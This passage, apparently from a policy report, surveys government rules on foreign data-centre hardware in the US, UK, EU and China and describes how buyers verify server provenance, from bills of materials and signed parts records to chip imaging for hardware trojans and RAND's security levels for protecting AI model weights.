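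Binding rules would most naturally come from the Commerce Department. A 2019 executive order lets Commerce block transactions in information and communications technology and services (ICTS) that have links to foreign adversaries. This power suits data centres better than the FCC's because it can cover software and support services as well as hardware, and can depend on who controls the supplier instead of where the factory is. In January 2025 Commerce used it to issue a rule barring certain software and communications hardware with links to China or Russia from connected cars, starting with software in model year 2027 cars. A similar rule for data centres could cover BMC firmware written by a Chinese-controlled company, which the FCC's component rule leaves out.

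In February 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration had shelved planned restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for American data centres, ahead of a summit then scheduled for April between Presidents Trump and Xi. The report, which The Standard carried as *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, says that officials also suspended a proposed ban on sales of TP-Link's routers. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) links the decision to a wider effort to improve relations with Beijing.

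The FCC has since taken over much of this work. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) observes that the administration appears to be using the Covered List in place of Commerce's powers. Jeydel, in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, questions what Commerce's ICTS office is now for. Goel and colleagues attribute the change to the list's breadth, speed and flexibility, and to the difficulty of challenging it in court. These advantages do not overcome the FCC's main limitation, which is that it controls whether a device can enter the market but has little say over who updates it afterwards.

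The reported draft ban on Chinese optical transceivers, covered earlier, would apply the list directly to data-centre equipment. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy adviser quoted in Gulf Times' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), wanted the supply chain to be secure "from the get-go". Goel and colleagues think other data-centre hardware could in theory go on the list too.

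Developers already face other federal security rules. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) highlights government reviews of foreign investment, Justice Department limits on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls. These govern who owns the site, who can see the data and where advanced chips end up, but they do not directly determine who may supply the firmware in a cooling unit.

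*Banned Chinese Telecoms Still Hold Data Center Footholds, Prompting $1M-A-Day Penalty Bill* (Scott, 2026) reports that Congress is also considering legislation to penalise the continued presence of banned Chinese carriers' equipment in American data centres. A fine of $1 million a day would soon exceed the value of a few racks of network equipment, so most companies would probably remove the equipment quickly.

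### Britain and the European Union

Britain, unlike Canada, has an enforceable order. In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. It reversed the decision six months later, after American sanctions cut Huawei off from chips whose quality British officials understood. Parliament gave ministers the necessary powers in 2021, and in October 2022 they issued legally binding directions to 35 telecoms companies. The companies had to stop installing Huawei equipment in 5G networks at once and must remove what remains by the end of 2027. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 10 per cent of its turnover.

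The directions do not apply to an independent data centre. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would regulate most data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. As introduced, it would also let ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. Ministers might be able to use that power against a particular supplier, although the bill does not name any.

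The European Union began by advising member states, in its 5G toolbox of January 2020, to restrict high-risk suppliers in the most sensitive parts of their networks, and left each state to decide how. By June 2023 only ten had used such powers, and the European Commission complained that the rest were too slow. Germany agreed with its carriers in 2024 to remove Huawei and ZTE from 5G cores by the end of 2026, but gave the carriers until the end of 2029 to replace the two companies' management software in the rest of the network. That is a long time to leave the software in place, since whoever controls it can reconfigure the equipment it manages.

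In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make restrictions compulsory through a new Cybersecurity Act. The EU could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and then restrict suppliers based in or controlled from that country. Mobile carriers would have 36 months to remove key components after the EU published its list of suppliers. The proposal also allows restrictions in 18 critical sectors, including digital infrastructure, so it could apply directly to data centres. It takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

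The proposal's focus on control suits firmware better than the American category listings do. It would treat a Chinese company's factory in Thailand as Chinese, and a German company's factory there as German. But officials would have to trace ownership, and a supplier could respond by selling a subsidiary to a friendly investor while continuing to write the subsidiary's code.

### China's restrictions on American technology

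China has similar fears about American equipment. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. The regulator cited serious security problems but did not describe them.

In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would consider more advanced projects individually. As reported, the Chinese rule is stricter than the FCC's category listings because it requires some projects to remove installed equipment, but narrower because it applies only to state-funded sites. But China has far fewer private alternatives to state money for large infrastructure, so the funding condition probably covers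 many projects.

The regulator's questions to NVIDIA about the H20 chip followed proposals in the US Congress to require location checks in exported AI chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the company's denial and argued that no chip should have a kill switch or backdoor, because criminals and hostile states would find and exploit it. He compared the idea with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan to put government-accessible encryption into telephones, which failed after researchers found flaws in it.

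NVIDIA has a good reason not to build a hidden function, as Reber argues, but that does not prove that none exists. Huawei's statement that it would refuse an order from Beijing has the same limit. The Chinese regulator could examine H20 chips and has published no evidence against them, which counts somewhat in NVIDIA's favour, just as Britain's inspections count somewhat in Huawei's.

### The charge of industrial policy

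Critics say such rules use security as a pretext for protecting domestic manufacturers. China's restrictions help Huawei sell its AI chips, and Goel and colleagues, who advise companies on the American rules, call the Covered List a tool of "security-driven industrial policy".

There is good evidence for the charge. The category listings treat allies and adversaries alike. Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that equipment from a close ally "does not present the same national security concerns". An application for conditional approval generally has to include a plan for manufacturing in the United States. According to the FCC notice of August 2026, the Pentagon concluded that inverters eligible for a domestic manufacturing tax credit do not pose the security risks it had identified, although eligibility for the credit is not a test of their firmware.

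The decision to shelve restrictions before a summit also weakens the official case. A government may reasonably delay a precaution in return for something more valuable, but it cannot then easily argue that the danger is urgent.

CCIA estimates the cost of the FCC's restrictions at $5.3 billion over five years, or $7.7 billion if the agency adopts its further proposals (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Submits FCC Comments on Expanded Supply Chain Risk List*). Project DISCO estimates $4.4 billion for the rules based on place of manufacture, or $880 million a year. The FCC estimates that banning all of the listed companies' hardware, firmware and software would cost under $50 million a year. The true gap is probably smaller, since a trade association has reason to estimate high and a regulator has reason to estimate low. It is still likely to be large, because a category ban affects every foreign manufacturer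 rather than only the few listed companies.

Supporters of the rules answer that dependence on foreign factories is itself a security problem. Officials might worry even about allies for this reason, since a blockade of Taiwan would stop shipments from trusted companies too. Supporters add that listing firms one at a time is too slow, because a new company can take over a banned one's customers. The tax credit is also less arbitrary than it looks, because in 2025 Congress denied it to manufacturers with certain Chinese ties and limited how much manufacturers claiming it can buy from such companies.

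That answer is convincing about shortages but much less so about espionage and sabotage, because a factory in Ohio can load firmware from anywhere. Reducing dependence requires alternative factories, while preventing tampering requires control over firmware and remote access. A foreign manufacturer with independently reviewed firmware and no plans for an American factory would be a useful test of the approval process. If the Pentagon refused that manufacturer while approving a domestic product whose updates came from a company it distrusted, the critics would be right about that decision.

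## How buyers and governments check where hardware comes from

A ban on a company's components works only if someone can find out which products contain them. A server's brand reveals little about who made its parts, so a careful buyer combines several checks between ordering the server and scrapping it.

Suppose an AI company orders 125 servers, each with eight accelerators. An American brand designed the servers in California, and a Taiwanese-owned contractor assembles them in Texas with parts from several countries. The table lists the checks the buyer could apply to one of these servers, roughly in order.

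| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's ownership and legal exposure | An owner or government that could give harmful orders | Hidden owners, and suppliers further down the chain | Buyer |
| Bill of materials | Parts and code from distrusted makers | Anything the maker omitted or never knew | Maker |
| Factory controls | Theft, substitution and careless handling | A dishonest factory that behaves well during visits | Maker, or buyer if it sends inspectors |
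| Tamper-evident shipping | An opened box | Tampering before packing, or skilful resealing | Usually buyer, as an extra |
| Signed record of parts | Parts swapped after the record was made | Altered parts that report the right identity | Maker creates it, buyer checks it |
| Teardown or imaging | Added or altered hardware in the sample | Everything outside the sample | Buyer, or chip designer |
| Acceptance test | Security features that do not work | Dormant functions | Buyer |
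| Monitoring until disposal | Later changes | Changes that look normal | Buyer |

Makers recover most of their share through the price.

### The companies behind the server

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the main American guidance. NIST publishes it as Special Publication 800-161 and last updated it in November 2024. It recommends that organisations manage supply-chain risk across the whole enterprise, in each line of business and in each system, so that a server holding model weights gets more scrutiny than one holding no sensitive data. It is voluntary for private companies. In December 2025 NIST added a fillable version of its questionnaire for deciding how far to investigate a supplier.

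The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies this guidance to AI laboratories. Its supplier review covers foreign ownership, control or influence, and whether the supplier can assess its own suppliers. The buyer also keeps an inventory of what each direct supplier provides, which systems use it and how critical those systems are.

The example server's only direct supplier may be the American brand. The company that wrote the BMC firmware could be two or three contracts away and need not appear in a minimal inventory. Thiergart and colleagues extend the investigation to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. NIST's remedy is "flow-down", which requires the main supplier to put the buyer's security terms into its own subcontracts. Flow-down gives the buyer a legal claim if something goes wrong, but it doesn't let the buyer see what a distant subcontractor is doing. A company ordering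 125 servers may also lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

Company names can mislead a reviewer too. In 2024, soon after researchers exposed security flaws in Eken's doorbell cameras, a company called Converge Beauty obtained new FCC identification numbers for "electrically identical" cameras. Eken employees had signed the paperwork, but a buyer who searched only for Eken's name would have missed the connection.

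### How reliable a bill of materials is

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a product's parts, and a software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in its code. If both are accurate, a buyer can search them for parts from a distrusted chipmaker or packages with a newly discovered flaw. For example, a flaw in open-source code sat in several makers' BMC firmware for about five years. An SBOM could help operators find the affected firmware once someone reports such a flaw.

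Hardware bills of materials (HBOMs) can differ even between two units of the same product. Tate, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bills of Materials*, compared HBOMs for two such units at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The first list had 156 entries, of which 35 (22 per cent) had no match in the second. The second had 169 entries, of which 46 (27 per cent) had no match in the first. The first unit's parts came from 17 vendors and the second's from 14, with 13 vendors in common. One unit also contained a circuit board that the other lacked.

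Some of these differences were clerical, such as a 5 typed as an S, or a part number recorded more fully in one list. Others were real, because the manufacturer had switched to an equivalent part during production. A loose comparison of names produced 743 possible matches, too many to check comfortably. Requiring matched parts to be in the same place in the product cut that to 21. A buyer should therefore ask for a list tied to the individual server, and should not treat every mismatch as a sign of tampering.

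A more basic problem with software lists is that automatic tools rarely identify the supplier. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it tested was less than 20 per cent accurate on suppliers and licences. It also found, while building its test data, that 74.4 per cent of the packages that projects depended on had no explicit version number. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the tools gave substantially different lists of the packages a project used, and that none ever filled in the mandatory supplier field.

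GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, automatically generates software bills of materials (SBOMs), and *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found supplier information missing from those too. When an SBOM omits a package's exact version, a program that searches for known flaws has to either report flaws that may not affect that version or ignore the package.

These studies looked mostly at ordinary software projects, and *Mind the Gap* covered only JavaScript and Rust, so their figures may not hold for server firmware. A firmware vendor also knows things about its code that an automatic tool cannot work out. Still, the supplier's name is the most important field for checking provenance, so a buyer who receives a machine-made SBOM should look at it first.

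A buyer without the source code can still examine the compiled firmware. Most tools for this recognise components by rules written for particular products, so they tend to miss unfamiliar ones. *RelicBOM* (2026) presents a method that also records components that have no rule or catalogue entry. Such a method is useful for checking the vendor's list of components, but it does not show that the code is harmless.

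### Four meanings of "made in"

Assume that the parts in one of the 125 servers cost $250,000 in total.

| Part | Where made | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight accelerators | Taiwan | $180,000 |
| Memory and drives | South Korea | $30,000 |
| Main processors | United States | $15,000 |
| Chassis, cooling and cables | United States | $15,000 |
| Circuit boards and power supplies | China | $9,900 |
| BMC chip | Taiwan | $100 |

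Whether this is an American server depends on the test.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Final assembly | American, because the contractor assembles it in Texas |
| Place of design | American for the server and accelerators, Taiwanese for the BMC chip |
| Domestic content | Foreign, because American parts make up 12 per cent of the cost |
| Ownership of the producer | American if the brand is the producer, Taiwanese if the contractor is |

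The domestic-content row uses the Buy American Act's 65 per cent standard, which the FCC applies to inverters and ground robots but not to servers. The threshold rises to 75 per cent for deliveries from 2029, according to *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, an alert from the American law firm Fenwick. A foreign company's design can pass if a factory in the United States builds it with enough American parts.

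Both the brand and the contractor could count as having "produced" the server under the FCC's broad guidance, described earlier. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, is stricter about labels. It allows an unqualified "Made in USA" claim only if all or virtually all of the product is American, so the brand could not make that claim for this server.

If the brand switched to accelerators made in Arizona at the same price, the domestic share would rise from 12 to 84 per cent and the server would pass even the 2029 threshold, but the BMC would be the same. Its chip accounts for 0.04 per cent of the cost, and the calculation does not include its firmware. All four results would stay the same even if a company that the buyer distrusts wrote that firmware.

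Domestic content is more useful for measuring dependence on foreign factories, since an expensive part is often hard to replace.

### The FCC's proposed inventories

The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which created the component rule, also proposes requiring applicants for equipment certification to submit a signed hardware bill of materials (HBOM) and software bill of materials (SBOM). Applicants would have to name the producer of the device and of every component, state where each was made, and give the share of component value from each country. They would have 30 days to report any change.

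About 72 per cent of the example server's value would be attributed to Taiwan, 12 per cent each to South Korea and the United States, and 4 per cent to China. These percentages would barely reflect the maker of the BMC chip, but the list of components would name that company, so the list is the more useful half of the proposal for security.

The FCC estimates that an SBOM would cost under $5,000 for each existing program and an HBOM up to $10,000 for each product. For a server model with ten firmware programs, that comes to at most $60,000, or $6 a server if the brand sells 10,000. The FCC also estimates that about half of the products seeking authorisation already meet the requirements. Its cost estimates cover gathering the information once. If manufacturers substitute parts as often as Tate and colleagues' comparison suggests, the 30-day updates could cost more than the first submission.

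The proposal as worded would also miss much of the equipment in a data centre, because it applies when a company seeks certification, which servers and switches without radios usually do not need. The FCC also asks about narrower versions. One would cover only categories already on the Covered List, such as routers and drones. Another would require origin details only for critical components; the FCC's examples include semiconductors and optical transceivers.

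A signed list of suppliers can still be false. On 21 July 2026 the FCC ordered Odyssey Robot to explain why it should keep its authorisations, alleging that the company had falsely claimed to make its drones in the United States. Officials found out only because the company had volunteered the name of an American assembler, which denied assembling them. The FCC cites the case as a reason to collect more information. Officials will probably also need to contact some of the companies named, since a false list would otherwise look much like an honest one.

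### What a conditional approval requires

Manufacturers seeking conditional approval for a foreign-produced device in one of the listed categories must disclose more. According to Fenwick, companies seeking approval for robots and inverters submit extensive documents on their corporate structure, investors, supply chain and manufacturing, along with their plan for American production. Officials assess each applicant's risk individually and may ask several rounds of questions.

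This is a better security check than a domestic-content percentage, because officials can ask who owns the manufacturer and follow up if the answer looks incomplete. The applicant bears most of the cost. A large company can probably absorb it, but a small foreign maker of pump controllers might decide that the American market isn't worth the trouble.

### The factory and the journey

A buyer cannot watch every server on the assembly line, so it relies largely on the maker's own controls. Intel's *Supply Chain Security Goes Digital* (2022), a technical paper written with Dell, describes the usual ones: screening staff, restricting access to data, securing buildings and auditing suppliers. Dell also offers tamper-evident packaging. The paper promotes both companies' products and gives no figures for how often an audit or a broken seal has revealed a problem.

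Seals are cheap and worth having, but the NSA's interception teams opened boxes and resealed them well enough that customers installed the equipment. A numbered seal helps only if the recipient gets the number separately from the shipment and checks it. The example servers may also stop at a rack integrator, which has a legitimate reason to open the boxes. The buyer then needs a record of who opened them, what they changed and which new seals they applied.

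NIST's guidance lists changes that should prompt an inspection, including new packaging, a different factory or a different seller. Focusing on these changes is a sensible use of limited effort, since a replacement power supply from an unfamiliar dealer deserves more attention than another identical server from the usual factory.

### Comparing the server with its signed record

When the server arrives, the buyer can compare it with a platform certificate, the signed form of the parts record that NIST's practice guide demonstrates. The process has three steps:

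1. At the factory, software reads the identities of the server's main components, such as model and serial numbers.
2. The maker signs the list and links it cryptographically to the server's trusted platform module, so that nobody can attach the list to another machine.
3. On arrival, the buyer's software reads the components again and compares them with the list.

Dell provides such certificates for its PowerEdge servers, and Intel makes component data available through a web portal. The comparison is automatic, so the buyer can check all 125 servers instead of a sample. An integrator that adds a network card can issue a supplementary certificate. Without one, the comparison will show a mismatch that looks like tampering.

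The check depends on the identity stored in each part being accurate. Resellers routinely rewrite the identity stored in optical transceivers, and someone could do the same to other parts with weak protection. A chip that an intruder has added to a board may have no readable identity, so it would produce no mismatch. The certificate also records whatever was in the server at the factory, including any part that was already bad.

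### Looking inside the hardware

Taking a server apart and comparing its boards with photographs of a trusted server's boards can reveal an added chip or radio. X-rays can show some of what is beneath a component without damaging it. Finding a change inside a chip is much harder. Ordinary X-rays lack the resolution, and methods that have it may need a particle accelerator as a light source. Laboratories more often destroy the chip, grinding or etching it down and photographing it with an electron microscope.

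Because this examination destroys chips, the buyer can test only a sample, which an attacker can exploit by altering very few. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a factory that does this within a batch. Suppose ten of the 1,000 accelerators in the order are altered. A random sample of five would have about a 5 per cent chance of including an altered one, and the buyer would have to destroy about 260 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. At $22,500 each, five accelerators would cost $112,500 and 260 would cost $5.85 million, before any laboratory fees.

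A tampered chip may look normal even under a microscope. In a 2023 exercise, one team made small changes to the design files of four already manufactured chips, and another tried to find the changes by comparing the altered files with images of the unaltered chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the second team missed some changes on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres.

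Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the images to see whether better analysis would help. Designers build chips from a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. The researchers compared cells by the positions of their vias, tiny vertical connections visible as bright dots. Their method found all the changes in the original exercise, but it could not distinguish five pairs of cells at 28 nanometres that had the same pattern of dots but did different things. Many of these pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

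| Chip generation | Identical-looking pairs of cells | How often the new method missed a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 1 | Nearly always for that pair, almost never for the next nine |
| 65 nanometres | 0 | About 20 per cent or less for eight of the ten closest pairs, about 50 per cent for two |
| 40 nanometres | 1 | Nearly always for that pair, much less for most others |
| 28 nanometres | 5 | Very often for those five, much less for others |

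Dorschel and colleagues made a small open-source processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges by swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version of its design. They worked with design files and simulations and did not manufacture the chip. Software tests might well catch such a crude change, because programs would do things they should not be able to do. A version that waited for a trigger would be harder to catch but would need many more altered cells.

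The results apply only to the imaging used in that exercise, and more expensive microscopy can distinguish some of the pairs. Leading accelerators have much smaller features than any chip in the study, so they are probably harder to check. BMC chips are closer to those in the study. For example, ASPEED's AST2600, which is common in recent servers, is a 28-nanometre chip.

The comparison also requires the chip's original layout, which companies such as NVIDIA do not give to customers. It is therefore mainly useful to chip designers checking a factory's work, and it would not reveal a function that the designer had included. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers avoid the indistinguishable cells in sensitive products, and say that doing so would have very little effect on chip area or speed.

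### Acceptance tests and life in the rack

Before accepting the order, the buyer can test whether the accelerators' protections work. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample to confirm that the server's main processor cannot read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation reports carry valid cryptographic proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. If the contract allows it, the buyer can refuse delivery when a test fails.

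These features have to be in the chip's design before manufacturing begins, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to negotiate them with chipmakers early. Only the largest customers are likely to have enough influence to do this. Smaller buyers benefit if the chipmaker includes the same features in its standard products.

Buyers need to keep checking servers after installation, because repairs and updates change them. Staff can spot unexpected changes by regularly comparing each server with a gold image, a reference copy of all its security-relevant software. Spare parts need the same checks as the original order. Vetting 125 servers thoroughly makes little sense if the buyer then installs unchecked replacement network cards from an online marketplace.

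When a server is retired, someone has to erase or destroy its drives and clear the passwords, certificates and network settings from the baseboard management controller (BMC) and other controllers. Destroying a part is safest but means it can't be resold. Amazon's published policy is to keep storage devices that held customers' data under its control until it has securely decommissioned them.

### What large operators do themselves

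The largest operators avoid some of these problems by designing more of the hardware themselves. Google says in its infrastructure security overview that it designs its own server boards and network equipment, vets component vendors and works with them to audit their parts. It also designs Titan, a security chip that it puts in servers and other devices. Amazon says its Nitro servers include a security chip that prevents the main processor from rewriting the board's firmware.

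Apple has described the most complete sequence of checks from factory to rack for the servers that run its Private Cloud Compute AI service. It takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, then seals each server and activates a switch that detects whether the server is opened. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using independent records, and an outside observer monitors the process. The server receives the certificate it needs to handle users' requests only after these checks.

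These are the companies' own accounts, and none of the companies says how many servers it has rejected, so outsiders cannot judge how well the checks work. Unlike an ordinary buyer, an operator that designs its own security chip has the original layout and can decide who signs the firmware, but it must still trust the factory that makes the chip.

Most companies cannot afford the fixed costs of this approach. If a security chip costs $50 million to develop, it adds $50 to the cost of each server for a company with a million servers, but $400,000 for a company with the 125 in the example. A smaller company would do better to choose a server that already has an independently reviewed root of trust.

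### RAND's recommendations for protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, based partly on interviews with 31 experts. Each level adds to the one below, and the measures for hardware suppliers become much stricter from the third level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main supply-chain measures |
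|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees | Buy from reviewed, reputable hardware makers, and require suppliers with access to sensitive material to match the buyer's own security |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Audit the source code of all hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use hardware developed in-house or recommended by highly trusted sources, inspect devices about once a week, and mathematically verify key components |

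The buyer of the example servers could meet most of the third level's requirements with a competent purchasing team. It could not reach the fourth level alone, because it would need access to its suppliers' source code. RAND called network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap" in this respect. Independent firmware reviews organised by the Open Compute Project have since narrowed this gap, at least for products whose makers take part.

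RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the fifth level, which would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lowest levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the third level was enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft of March 2026 calls for inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Where encrypted traffic passes between buildings, it requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. According to the draft, someone who alters a chip during manufacturing could still bypass every other protection. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme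 of vetted chip factories might address this risk, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach from model weights to research secrets. It introduces supply-chain assurance at its third security level and "compartmentalized supply chains" at the top two, and warns that some of the strictest measures could take years to prepare. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach RAND's fifth level, with hardware security first on its list of needs.

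RAND advises relying on a few highly trusted hardware makers. This conflicts somewhat with the NIST control on using diverse suppliers, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt for critical components where feasible. RAND's advice suits the protection of model weights because fewer suppliers are easier to inspect thoroughly. Using diverse suppliers is better for an operator more worried about a simultaneous shutdown, as in the earlier comparison of BMC firmware images.
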